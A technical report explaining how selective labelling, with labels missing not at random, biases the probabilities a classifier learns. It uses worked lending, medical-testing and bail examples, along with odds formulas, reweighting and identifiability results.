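# Selection bias when labels are missing not at random: how selective labelling distorts learned probabilities

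## Missing labels and predicted probabilities: the background

A classifier learns from past cases with known outcomes, called labels, and then estimates the probability of each outcome in new cases. Often only some past cases have labels, because a person or a rule decided which cases to follow up. That decision can distort the probabilities the classifier learns.

Lending is the standard example. A bank that wants to predict default has repayment records only for the loans it granted, but it will use the model on everyone who applies, including the kinds of people it used to reject. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a missing-data problem, in which the bank has every application but lacks outcomes for the ones it rejected.

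We write x for the recorded features the model receives, such as income and age. Y is the outcome, here 1 for default and 0 for repayment. S is 1 if the case has a label and 0 if not. U is a hidden feature, meaning one that influenced the labelling decision but is not among the model's inputs. The full population is every case to which the bank will apply the model, labelled or not.

A predicted probability of 0.16 for one applicant means that, of all applicants with the same features x, about 16 in 100 would default if the bank lent to them. This probability is written P(Y=1|x). A model that learns from the labelled cases alone (a labelled-only model) instead estimates P(Y=1|x,S=1), the default rate among applicants with those features who got the loan. Whether the two probabilities agree depends on how the bank chose whom to lend to.

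A rejected applicant has no outcome Y, because nobody can default on a loan they did not get. In medicine, by contrast, an untested patient either has the disease or does not, and it may become apparent later.

### Three ways for labels to go missing

The labelling mechanism is the process, human or automatic, that determines which cases get a label. Statisticians classify these mechanisms by what the selection depends on.

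Labels are missing completely at random (MCAR) when labelling is unrelated to both the features and the outcome: P(S=1|x,y) = P(S=1). For example, if a technician drops a rack of blood samples, the surviving results are a random sample of all the results. In lending, MCAR would mean approving loans at random, so Kozodoi and colleagues do not consider this case.

Labels are missing at random (MAR) when labelling depends only on recorded features: P(S=1|x,y) = P(S=1|x). Suppose a clinic records every patient's age and tests all patients over 60 and one in ten younger patients, chosen at random. The name "missing at random" is misleading here, because older patients are heavily over-represented among the test results. But at any given age, the tested patients are typical of all patients of that age, so being tested carries no further information about the outcome, and P(Y=1|x,S=1) equals P(Y=1|x).

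Labels are missing not at random (MNAR) when labelling is related to the outcome even among cases with the same recorded features, so that P(S=1|x,y) differs from P(S=1|x). For example, chatbot users may rate an answer mainly when it annoyed them. Of two answers with the same recorded features, the bad one is then more likely to be rated, so the rated answers make the chatbot look worse than it is.

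Zadrozny (2004) showed in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* that MAR protects methods that model P(Y=1|x) directly, such as logistic regression, provided every kind of case has some chance of a label. Other methods can still go wrong even under MAR. In one experiment on census-type data, Zadrozny made people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training set. With more training data, logistic regression closed the gap to a model trained on an unbiased sample, but naive Bayes, a simpler method that treats the features as independent within each class, got worse. Logistic regression also needs a curve of the right shape. Banasik and Crook (2007) point out in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection* that a straight line may describe accepted applicants well but miss a bend that begins among the less reliable ones.

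### How a hidden feature turns MAR into MNAR

Banks do not always follow their own scoring models. A loan officer may reject an applicant with a good score after seeing a county court judgment against them (in Britain, a court's ruling that a person owes a debt). Kozodoi et al. and Banasik and Crook both use this example. The judgment is a hidden feature if the next model does not receive it as an input.

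Suppose 1,000 applicants have the same x, and 200 of them have a judgment while 800 don't. Within each group, approval is independent of whether an applicant would repay.

| | Applicants | Would default | Approved | Approved and defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judgment | 800 | 80 (10%) | 600 | 60 (10%) |
| Judgment | 200 | 80 (40%) | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| Together | 1,000 | 160 (16%) | 650 | 80 (12.3%) |

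A model trained only on labelled applicants, without access to the judgment, learns the 12.3% default rate in the bottom row, while the rate for all applicants is 16%. The labels are MNAR because a future defaulter had a 50% chance of approval (80 of 160) and a future repayer with the same recorded features had a 68% chance (570 of 840). The size of the error depends on the ratio of those two chances.

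If the judgment is added to x, the model learns 10% for one group and 40% for the other, and both figures are right for the full population. The bank behaves as before, but the labels are MAR again because the model now has the information the bank used to decide. Banasik and Crook present the two situations as a pair in the same way.

The hidden feature causes bias only if it is related to both the outcome and the labelling. Suppose the officer had rejected more applications on busy Fridays, and Friday's applicants were no worse than others with the same x. The rejections would have left fewer labelled examples, but leaving out the weekday would not have caused bias. Since nobody can be sure in advance which influences are harmless, Zadrozny advises giving the classifier every variable that affected selection, even those with no direct effect on the outcome.

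But a column for judgments would not help if the officers had rejected all 200 applicants with a judgment, because none of them would have a label. Banasik and Crook make the same point about a bank that rejects every unemployed applicant and so can't use unemployment as a variable. Statisticians use the term overlap for the requirement that every group have some chance of being labelled. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) lists overlap as a separate assumption from MAR.

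Many hidden features are also hard to record. The same paper mentions "soft information" such as interviews and free text, and *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (2026) mentions details that a caseworker hears in conversation and never logs. A feature can also become hidden after decisions have been made. Kozodoi and colleagues note that a new privacy rule may forbid a lender to use a variable that its old model relied on, even though that variable influenced past approvals.

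### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated in a population if its predicted probabilities match the frequencies there, so that a fifth of the cases it puts at 20% turn out positive. A claim that a model is calibrated must therefore name the population. In the loan example, the model that gives all 1,000 applicants 12.3% is calibrated among the 650 whom the bank approved, so the bank could check it against its own books every year and find nothing wrong. But the prediction is 3.7 percentage points too low for applicants as a whole.

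A model can also be calibrated but unable to tell a good risk from a bad one, for example if it gives every applicant the average default rate. The usual measure of this ability is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots the share of positive cases scoring above a cut-off against the share of negative cases above it, as the cut-off moves through the range of scores. The area equals the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and anything below 0.5 means the order is reversed.

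The AUC compares a random positive with a random negative, so it also depends on the population they come from. An AUC computed on labelled cases can therefore be wrong even under MAR. MAR keeps the probability right at each x, but the AUC also depends on how common each x is, and labelled cases have a different mix. Kozodoi and colleagues expect a credit model to look better than it is when tested on accepted applicants. Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, a review of the same problem in diagnostic testing, reports that an AUC from tested patients alone can be too low or too high, depending on who got tested and how accurate the test is. I would not assume either direction without knowing the labelling mechanism.

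### How separate fields met the problem

The theory comes from statistics, where Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst may ignore the process that made data go missing. "Missing at random" (MAR) is part of the answer. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, found that Rubin's paper did not use the companion term MCAR, which came later, and that later authors had also changed the meaning of MAR without saying so. Rubin's condition applied only to the pattern of missing data that actually occurred, while most later authors require it for every pattern that could have occurred. Two statisticians once disagreed in print over whether a dataset with no missing values was MAR, because they were using different definitions. The definitions above follow the later usage, which describes the mechanism itself.

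In economics, Heckman studied missing wages in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1977), a working paper later published in a journal in 1979. Economists see a market wage only for women who have a job, and those women took the job partly because of what it paid. Heckman showed that the missing wages act like a missing explanatory variable in the regression, which can make irrelevant variables look important. For example, having children affects whether a woman works, so in a sample of working women it can appear to affect her wage even if it doesn't. Economists call this sample selection bias, and Heckman corrected for it by estimating the selection along with the wage.

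Doctors met this problem when they tried to measure how accurate their tests were. The definitive check for a disease may be a biopsy, and few patients with a normal first result have one. Alonzo traces the name "work-up bias" to Ransohoff and Feinstein in 1978 and "verification bias" to Begg and Greenes in 1983. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) describe a hypothetical screening programme with 500 patients. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have the disease. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have the disease. Among the patients who have a biopsy, the scan is abnormal for 50 of the 55 with the disease (a sensitivity of 91%) and normal for 35 of the 60 without it (a specificity of 58%).

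Begg and Greenes's correction applies the disease rate among biopsied patients to everyone with the same scan result. That gives about 67 diseased patients with abnormal scans and 50 with normal ones, so sensitivity falls to 57% and specificity rises to 91%. The chance of disease after an abnormal scan is two in three both before and after the correction. The labels here are MAR, so selection leaves the probability of disease at a given x intact, although it badly distorts sensitivity and specificity. If doctors had also chosen patients for biopsy by unrecorded symptoms, both the two-in-three figure and the correction would be unreliable.

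Lenders use the term "reject inference", which names the remedy for selective labelling rather than the problem. Hand and Henley (1993), in *Can reject inference ever work?*, describe it as inferring the good or bad status of rejected applicants. Banasik and Crook use the term more broadly, for attempts to correct a model using the characteristics of rejected applicants.

Machine learning researchers took up the problem late. Zadrozny adopted the economists' term in 2004 but concentrated on MAR, as a more realistic working assumption for classifiers than no bias at all. The phrase "selective labels" dates from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which studies decisions such as bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released the defendant. The paper focuses on the MNAR case, in which judges act on information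 that is not in the data. Researchers in the different fields have since begun to cite one another. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) treats selective labels as a special case of missing data, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), on predicting heart disease from electrocardiograms, calls verification bias a closely related problem.

The fields still use different terms, which makes them harder to read together. What this report calls MNAR, Alonzo's review calls "nonignorable" missingness, papers on bail refer to as "unobservables" or "unmeasured confounders", and econometricians call a failure of "selection on observables".

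### Why some evidence is stronger than other evidence

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working as a student with a microlending company that wanted to compare a model with its loan officers. When the officers had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the company could use the repayment record to see which was right. It had no repayment record for applicants the officers had refused and the model would have approved, though a lender would need those outcomes to learn whether it could safely lend to more people.

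Every study of the problem has to work around that gap. Researchers can prove mathematically what a given labelling mechanism does to a model, for any bank that fits the assumptions, but the proof does not show which mechanism a particular bank has. They can also take a dataset in which every label is known, hide some of the labels, and measure the effect on the model exactly. However, the researchers choose the rule for hiding labels, and real loan officers may behave differently.

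Labelling a random sample is the most direct approach, since random selection does not depend on the outcome. It is also expensive, because the lender must knowingly make bad loans. Banasik and Crook had data from a credit supplier that occasionally accepted almost every applicant and absorbed the losses to learn from them. Kozodoi and colleagues, who had a sample of randomly approved loans, knew of only a few earlier studies with similar data.

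Judges cannot release defendants at random to collect outcome data. Researchers instead use the fact that lenient judges release some defendants whom stricter judges would detain, and observe those defendants' outcomes. This works only if the judges receive similar cases, and the outcomes of defendants whom even the most lenient judge detains remain unknown. In medicine, researchers can find disease that doctors missed in the later records of untested patients. But some missed disease never leads to a recorded event, and an event months later is an imperfect substitute for the test result the patient would have had at the time.

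## How selective labelling changes the probability a model learns

Anyone who knows the labelling mechanism can work out exactly which probability a labelled-only model will learn, given enough data and a flexible enough model. The calculation uses odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. Take all the cases with the same recorded features x. The number of labelled positives is the number of positives times their chance of getting a label, and the same goes for negatives. Dividing labelled positives by labelled negatives gives a form of Bayes' rule:

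P(Y=1|x,S=1) / P(Y=0|x,S=1) = [P(Y=1|x) / P(Y=0|x)] × r(x)

where r(x) = P(S=1|x,Y=1) / P(S=1|x,Y=0).

The selection ratio r(x) is the chance that a positive case with features x is labelled, divided by the chance that a negative case with the same features is labelled. The odds of a positive among labelled cases are the true odds times r(x). If r(x) is 1, labels are MAR at that x and the model learns the right probability. The learned probability is too low when r(x) is below 1 and too high when it is above 1. Since r(x) can be any positive number, the learned probability can be almost anything between 0 and 1, whatever the true probability is.

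*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* also gives a formula for untested patients, which replaces the probabilities of having a label with the probabilities of not having one. Whenever r(x) is above 1, the corresponding ratio for untested patients is below 1, so the rates in the two groups always fall on opposite sides of the true rate.

### The loan example

A hidden feature U affects the result through the two chances in the selection ratio. If the officer decides on the basis of x and U, each chance is an average over the values of U:

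P(S=1|x,y) = sum over u of P(S=1|x,u) × P(u|x,y)

Suppose 1,000 applicants have the same x, and 200 of them would default. When interviewing them, a loan officer notices a red flag in some, such as an evasive answer about other debts, but doesn't record it. The flag is present in 150 of the 200 who would default and 150 of the 800 who would repay. The officer approves 10% of flagged applicants and 90% of the others.

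| | Applicants | Would default | Approved | Approved and defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red flag | 300 | 150 (50%) | 30 | 15 (50%) |
| No red flag | 700 | 50 (7.1%) | 630 | 45 (7.1%) |
| Together | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 660 | 60 (9.1%) |

Three quarters of the defaulters face a 10% approval rate and one quarter face a 90% rate, so their average approval rate is 30%. The average for repayers is 75%. The selection ratio is therefore 0.30/0.75 = 0.4, which reduces the odds of default from a true value of 0.25 (a 20% default rate) to 0.1 in the labelled data (9.1%). Of the 340 rejected applicants, 140 (41%) would have defaulted.

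Adding the flag to the model's inputs would remove the bias, as adding the court judgment did. The model would then learn a probability of 50% for flagged applicants and 7.1% for the rest.

With a yes-or-no feature like this one, the gap between defaulters' and non-defaulters' chances of approval (30% minus 75%, or −45 points) is the product of two other gaps. The flag changes the chance of approval from 90% to 10%, a difference of −0.8. It appears on 75% of defaulters and 18.75% of non-defaulters, a difference of 0.5625. Multiplying the two differences gives −0.45. So if the flag barely predicts default, even an officer who follows it strictly distorts the learned probabilities only slightly.

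### When positive cases are more likely to get a label

Lenders and judges withhold the label from people they expect to turn out badly. If their hidden information is any good, the selection ratio for the bad outcome is below 1 and a labelled-only model underestimates the risk. Doctors and tax auditors do the opposite, because they go looking for positives. (An officer whose hunches were worse than useless would reverse the direction.)

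Suppose 10% of patients with a given x have a disease, and doctors test 80% of the sick and 20% of the well, relying partly on symptoms that nobody records. Out of 1,000 patients, 80 of the 100 sick ones and 180 of the 900 well ones get a test. The selection ratio is 4, and a model trained only on the tested patients learns a risk of 80/260, or 30.8%, about three times the true risk.

Rome and Kreisel, in *Risk Minimization Under Sampling Bias Arising from Customer Interactions*, describe an internet provider that can measure every customer's connection but learns whether a customer has a problem only if they call. They assume that customers without a problem call at the same rate whatever the measurements show, and that customers with a problem call at least as often as those without. Under those assumptions, they prove that the labelled-only probability is not too low at any x. Given the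 odds formula, the second assumption is enough by itself, because it means that r(x) is at least 1.

A tempting shortcut is to treat everyone without a test as healthy. In the disease example that gives 80/1,000, or 8%. In general the shortcut makes the model learn

P(Y=1|x) × P(S=1|x,Y=1),

the true probability times the share of positives who got a label. It can never be too high, and it came close to the true 10% here only because doctors tested most of the sick. Had they tested 20% of the sick, it would have given 2%. If the share is the same at every x, all the predictions shrink by the same factor and the ranking of patients survives. This is a standard assumption in positive-unlabelled learning, a branch of machine learning for data in which only positives have labels. But if doctors are slower to test the sick in one group, the shortcut makes that group look healthier than it is.

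The default rate across all applicants is 6% if all 340 rejected applicants would have repaid, and 40% if they would all have defaulted. Narrowing that range requires further assumptions.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes a more cautious version of the shortcut. The method trains a model to predict the human decision, which is known for every case. Where that model gives a case less than a 5% chance of receiving a label, the method fills in the outcome that the experts evidently expected. It leaves out all other unlabelled cases. This approach assumes that experts are right when they all agree.

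De-Arteaga and her co-authors tested the method on calls to the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, covering 47,305 children between 2010 and 2014. Call workers decide whether to investigate, and the outcome is whether a child is placed outside the home within two years. On the real data, the filled-in labels made almost no difference to performance, probably because the model could rarely predict with near certainty that workers would dismiss a call. The researchers then altered the data so that workers dismissed every call below a high threshold and were always right to do so. A model trained only on labelled calls then did badly on the dismissed calls, but this was visible only when the test set included them. Because the altered data made the method's key assumption true by construction, the result cannot show whether real call workers are right when they agree. De-Arteaga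 and her co-authors acknowledge that the method also does not address hidden features that make workers disagree.

### How the error varies from case to case

The calculations so far concern a single x. To see what happens to a whole model, it helps to take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition:

learned log-odds at x = true log-odds at x + log r(x)

Logistic regression models the log-odds as an intercept plus a weighted sum of the features, so the effect of selection depends on how log r(x) changes with x.

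If the ratio is the same everywhere, only the intercept moves. Researchers sometimes arrange this on purpose. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, had 303,814 records of pairs of countries in a given year, of which only 1,042 were at war. They showed that a researcher can collect data on all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, fit an ordinary logistic regression, and then subtract a constant from the intercept. The constant is

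ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))],

where τ is the share of positives in the population and ȳ is their share in the sample. This is log r. (With the loan figures, τ = 0.2 and ȳ = 1/11, and the expression in the brackets is 0.4.) The same shift applies to any model that outputs log-odds, whatever the shape of its curve, as a short proof in *MMIL* (2024), on finding disease-related cells, makes clear.

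The correction needs τ, which King and Zeng had because historians keep lists of wars, but a bank doesn't know τ, the share of all its applicants who would default. The correction also fails if the ratio only looks constant. King and Zeng give the example of comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who don't have the disease. The hospital patients all sought care and found the right specialist, so a model may mistake signs of good access to medicine for signs of cancer.

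Even a constant ratio can badly distort probabilities if nobody corrects for it. Practitioners often discard negatives at random until the two classes are equally common, because they believe this helps a classifier learn. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, did so with census data in which 24% of people were positive. This multiplies the odds by about 3.2, so a true probability of 20% becomes 44%. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies rose from 0.022 to 0.123. Across five datasets the AUC fell only from 0.850 to 0.839, so anyone checking only the ranking would have noticed little. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* reports the same pattern for logistic regression, with strong overestimates of the rarer outcome and no gain in AUC.

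In Liu's most unbalanced dataset, with 70 negatives for every positive, the gap rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this to the small training set of about 50 cases, because a model trained on a balanced random sample of the same size did just as badly. But the random sample was balanced too, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of selection. The odds formula alone predicts an error of this order, since multiplying the odds by 70 turns a 1.4% risk into 50%.

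If the ratio varies with x, the curve bends. In Rome and Kreisel's simulation, customers call at a base rate of 20%, but those with a problem call more often once their probability of a problem, given the measurements, passes a threshold. With the threshold at 40%, the odds formula gives the following.

| True probability | Selection ratio | Learned probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 20% |
| 40% | 1 | 40% |
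| 60% | 2 | 75% |
| 80% | 3 | 92% |

Changing the intercept can't correct this curve, because it would also shift the low predictions, which are already right. The distortion may not matter if the provider only wants to know whether a problem is more likely than not. Rome and Kreisel prove that yes-or-no classifications at the 50% mark stay optimal when the threshold is at least 50%, and they conclude that biased data need no adjustment in this setting. That conclusion is reasonable for the classifications, but a provider that used the 92% to plan how many engineers to send would send too many.

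If the selection ratio varies enough between groups, their risk ranking reverses. Suppose one group of patients has a true risk of 10% and a selection ratio of 4, and another has a true risk of 20% and a ratio of 1. The model learns 30.8% for the safer group and 20% for the riskier one. The ranking reverses when the selection ratios differ by a larger factor than the true odds. Here the ratios differ by a factor of 4 and the true odds by 2.25.

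Ordinary medical practice can produce such a pattern. If an electrocardiogram (ECG) looks alarming, doctors test the patient regardless of other findings, so the ratio is close to 1. If it looks normal, they test only patients who worry them for some other reason, and the ratio is high. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* models this with a disease that has one form visible on the ECG and one invisible. Under the most selective testing policy in its simulation, the selection ratio for the invisible form is about 6 for the most normal ECG and 1 for the most abnormal. When the invisible form causes 70% of cases, the simulation gives the following probabilities.

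| | Most normal ECG | Most abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| True risk, all patients | 35% | 56% |
| Risk among tested patients (what the model learns) | 75% | 56% |
| Risk among untested patients | 14% | 56% |

The model's probabilities were exactly right for tested patients, but its AUC among untested patients was 0.38, worse than guessing, so it tended to rank patients with the disease below those without it. This reversal appeared only when testing was selective and part of the disease was also invisible on the ECG. The same researchers also found reversed rankings in real heart patients.

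### Biased and over-confident predictions

Selective labelling can miscalibrate a model without making it over-confident, though people often describe miscalibrated models that way. A prediction is biased if it is too high or too low, whereas a model is over-confident if its low predictions are too low and its high ones too high. The 30.8% in the testing example is biased upwards, but it is less extreme than the true 10% because it is closer to 50%.

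A model becomes over-confident when the selection ratio rises with the true risk, from below 1 for low-risk cases to above 1 for high-risk ones. The example of customers who call their internet provider comes close to this pattern, since the predictions are correct for low-risk customers and too high for high-risk ones. If the ratio falls as the risk rises, the curve flattens and the model is under-confident, understating the differences in risk between cases. If the log of the ratio falls faster than the true log-odds rise, the curve reverses and the model predicts lower probabilities for higher-risk cases.

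In lending, selective labelling may often flatten the learned risk curve. Suppose a bank approves nearly everyone with an excellent score, but lets an officer choose carefully among weaker applicants. For a strong group with a 5% default risk and a ratio of 1, the model learns 5%. For a weak group with a 40% risk and a ratio of 0.3, it learns 17%. The model still ranks the two groups correctly, but it underestimates risk most for the applicants who are most likely to default.

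### Why a test on held-out labels finds nothing wrong

Data scientists usually check calibration by setting aside some labelled cases before training and comparing the model's predictions for them with the actual outcomes. This can reveal overfitting, where a model has memorised chance patterns in its training data, but it can't reveal selection bias, because the cases set aside went through the same selection as the rest. If the bank sets aside 132 of its 660 approved applicants, about 12 of them will default, and a prediction of 9.1% will appear perfectly calibrated.

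The test gives the wrong model the better score. The table compares a model that predicts the labelled rate for all 1,000 applicants with one that predicts the true rate. It uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better.

| Prediction for everyone | Brier score, approved | Brier score, rejected | Brier score, all |
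|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1% (labelled rate) | 0.083 | 0.345 | 0.172 |
| 20% (true rate) | 0.095 | 0.287 | 0.160 |

The bank can compute only the column for approved applicants, where the wrong model has the better score. If it chose by that column, it would pick the 9.1% model.

Recalibrating the model on held-out labels doesn't help either, because a bank's held-out cases represent only the people it approved. Liu found that a simple recalibration step more than repaired the damage from one form of resampling, which adds synthetic positives. That worked because the held-out cases still represented the population Liu cared about.

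The final column of the table is a weighted average of the other two, and the same holds for any loss, meaning any measure of error averaged over cases:

full-population loss = P(S=1) × labelled loss + P(S=0) × unlabelled loss

The 9.1% model's loss in the target population is 0.66 × 0.083 + 0.34 × 0.345 = 0.172. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) defines the generalisation gap as a model's loss in the target population minus its loss in the selected sample. When only labels are missing, the gap equals the unlabelled share times the difference between unlabelled and labelled loss, which here is 0.34 × 0.262 = 0.089.

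The gap can also be negative, which makes it a poor guide to calibration. In the testing example, the prediction of 30.8% has a Brier score of 0.213 among tested patients and 0.133 among all patients. The score is better in the full population because most people there are healthy and so easier to predict. But the prediction is about three times the true rate of 10%, and predicting 10% would have scored 0.090.

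In some fields the population changes as well as the labelling. Dunn and Beltran (2026), in *Beyond survivorship bias*, consider models that predict whether a candidate drug is toxic. Chemists discarded many molecules that looked dangerous before anyone measured their effects, and generative AI now proposes similar molecules. Dunn and Beltran divide the gap between a model's measured loss and its loss in the new use into three parts, which come from changes in biological context (such as the dose), the new mix of molecules, and the historical selection. They describe this as an accounting identity, which holds by arithmetic and does not give the size of any part, so a company whose safety model fails on new molecules would need other evidence to tell which of the three caused the failure.

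### Why more data of the same kind don't help

The odds formula does not depend on the number of cases. With ten times as many applicants and the same officer, the bank would have 6,600 labels and the model would still learn 9.1%. The 95% confidence interval, which allows only for chance variation, would narrow from about 7–11% to 8–10%, making the bank more confident in the wrong figure.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out how much a selected sample is worth. For any sample from a finite population,

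sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where f is the share of the population in the sample and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation between that quantity and being in the sample. The identity is exact and assumes nothing about how people came to be in the sample.

Applied to the loan example, the quantity is default, f is 0.66 and σ is 0.4. The correlation between default and approval is about −0.38. Multiplying −0.38 by √(0.34/0.66) and by 0.4 gives −0.109, which is the difference between 9.1% and 20%. A small random sample would also miss the true rate, but only by chance, and the size of its typical error is known. Meng uses this to find the random sample with the same mean squared error. Its size is approximately

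f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

which comes to about 13. The bank's 660 repayment records are therefore worth about as much as the outcomes of 13 applicants chosen at random, if the aim is to estimate the default rate among all 1,000. With 10,000 applicants and 6,600 records, the answer would still be about 13, since f and ρ stay the same.

Much weaker correlations can do as much harm in large populations. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Donald Trump in 2016 and reporting it in a large American election survey. With that correlation, an estimate based on answers from 2.3 million people (1% of eligible voters) is about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400. "The more the data, the surer we fool ourselves," Meng writes. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) and *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) have since applied the result to machine learning, where developers often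 respond to a weak model by collecting more data from the same sources.

A higher f does help, because once nearly everyone has a label, the few missing outcomes can't move the average very far. But f rises only if the bank approves a larger share of applicants, which is a policy change with its own drawbacks. The bank also can't estimate ρ from its own records, because everyone with a known outcome was approved, and a correlation with approval can't be calculated when approval never varies. Meng could estimate the correlation for the 2016 survey because the election later showed how the whole country had voted.

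Meng's identity is about averages, but a model makes a separate prediction at each x. The calculation above therefore applies to one group of applicants at a time, and the correlation may differ between groups.

### What reweighting can repair

The usual remedy for an unrepresentative sample is to give more weight to the kinds of cases it has too few of. Whether this works depends on what determines which cases get labelled. Zadrozny distinguishes four kinds of selection, and the selection ratio behaves differently in each.

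| Labelling depends on | Selection ratio | Labelled-only probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Neither x nor y | 1 | Right |
| x only | 1 at every x | Right wherever labels exist |
| y only | The same at every x | Log-odds off by a constant |
| Both x and y | Varies with x | Log-odds off by a different amount at each x |

Where labelling depends on both, Zadrozny thought the right probabilities could not be learned unless the analyst can find the additional variables that control selection. That is a little too pessimistic, because the callers that Rome and Kreisel describe belong in this row, and the direction of the error is known even though its size isn't.

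Zadrozny's main theorem is that under MAR, the second row, weighting each labelled case by P(S=1)/P(S=1|x) makes the average loss over labelled cases equal the average loss over the full population, for any classifier and any loss. This importance weighting counts a case from a group with 10% of its cases labelled nine times as much as a case from a group with 90% labelled. A bank can compute the weights without knowing outcomes, because they depend only on x and S, which it has for every applicant.

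The proof multiplies the labelled distribution by the weight. By Bayes' rule, the product is

[P(S=1) / P(S=1|x)] × P(x,y|S=1) = [P(S=1|x,y) / P(S=1|x)] × P(x,y)

Under MAR, P(S=1|x,y) equals P(S=1|x), so the fraction on the right is 1 and leaves P(x,y), the full population's distribution. Under MNAR, the fraction depends on y. In the loan example, it is 0.30/0.66 = 0.45 for defaulters and 0.75/0.66 = 1.14 for repayers. The weighted sample represents 1,000 people but includes 91 defaulters instead of 200. Weighting leaves the default rate at 9.1% because all the approved applicants in the example have the same x and so the same weight.

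Zadrozny's experiments covered only MAR selection. In the census experiment, age determined who entered the training set, and every model received age as an input. Besides logistic regression and naive Bayes, Zadrozny tested a decision tree, which performed surprisingly well, and a support vector machine, which looks for a boundary between the classes. The support vector machine was at a steady disadvantage however much data it had. Zadrozny compared the share of wrong classifications, so these results don't show what happened to the predicted probabilities.

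Zadrozny tested the weights on records of charity donors, keeping 30% of poorer donors and 90% of richer ones and then trying to recover the average gift of 15.62. The unweighted estimates were consistently too high, while the weighted ones centred on 15.62 but varied slightly more from sample to sample. The test concerned measurement more than training, and Zadrozny argues that weighting matters most for measurement, because any average over labelled cases depends on which cases were labelled.

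Weighting can also deal with MNAR when the analyst has the hidden feature, even if the model isn't allowed to use it. Suppose the bank finds the officer's old interview notes and can see who had a red flag. It can weight each approved applicant by one over the approval rate for their group, without giving the model the flag as an input. The 30 flagged applicants count ten times each, which gives 150 defaulters and 150 repayers. The 630 others count 1.11 times each, which gives 50 defaulters and 650 repayers. The total is 200 defaulters in 1,000, which is the true rate. The estimate is noisier, though, because 30 people represent 300.

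*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* includes the same comparison for the simulated ECG patients. Weights based on the ECG alone left the AUC among untested patients unchanged at 0.378, while weights that also used the hidden clinical signal raised it to 0.638. The true testing probabilities were known in the simulation, but real analysts must estimate them, and Liu and colleagues point out that developers of medical models rarely observe every factor that affected which patients entered their data.

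Even with complete notes, weighting can't correct for a group that had no chance of a label, because the group has no labelled cases to weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. Dunn and Beltran make the same point about molecules that a safety rule always kept out of the laboratory. A model that scores such cases extrapolates from cases outside the group.

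## What the labelled data cannot settle, and the bounds that remain

A bank could use the odds formula to recover the true default rate if it knew the selection ratio, but no real bank does. Of the 1,000 applicants in the loan example, the bank knows only that 600 repaid, 60 defaulted, and the officer rejected the other 340, who have no outcome. An officer could have produced these counts with or without useful hidden information.

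### Two explanations for the same records

| | Officer with hidden information (MNAR) | Officer without it (MAR) |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate, all applicants | 20% | 9.1% |
| Approval rate, future defaulters | 30% | 66% |
| Approval rate, future repayers | 75% | 66% |
| Approved and repaid | 600 | 600 |
| Approved and defaulted | 60 | 60 |
| Rejected | 340 | 340 |
| Rejected who would have defaulted | 140 | 31 |

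The explanations differ only in rows the bank can't see. Both reproduce the records exactly, so no test on those records can distinguish between them. Each explanation has three unknowns (the default rate and the two approval rates), but the records give only two independent proportions, because the three counts must add up to the total.

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that this is true in general. They split any fitted MNAR model into three parts: how often each pattern of missing values occurs, how the recorded values are distributed within each pattern, and how the missing values are distributed given the recorded ones. Only the first two parts affect the fit, because nobody observed the missing values. An analyst can therefore replace the third part with the distribution that MAR implies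 without changing the fit. When only one outcome can be missing, the replacement gives unlabelled cases the same outcome proportions as labelled cases with the same features. This is why the MAR column shows 31 defaulters among the 340 rejected applicants.

The theorem means that a good fit is not evidence for either MAR or MNAR, and the theorem itself does not make MAR more likely. A bank can sometimes rule out MCAR, for example by finding that rejected applicants have lower incomes than approved ones, but that finding is compatible with both MAR and MNAR.

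Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a survey of 2,074 Slovenians, taken a month before the December 1990 vote on independence from Yugoslavia. The survey asked whether they favoured independence and whether they would vote. Staying at home counted as a No, so the aim was to estimate the share who would turn out and vote Yes. Many answered "don't know". Treating these missing answers as No gives an estimate of 69.4%, and treating them as Yes gives 90.4%. Nine models of the missing answers produced estimates between 74.1% and 89.2%. Four fitted the recorded answers perfectly, and the MAR counterpart of each of those four gave 89.2%. The share in the actual vote was 88.5%.

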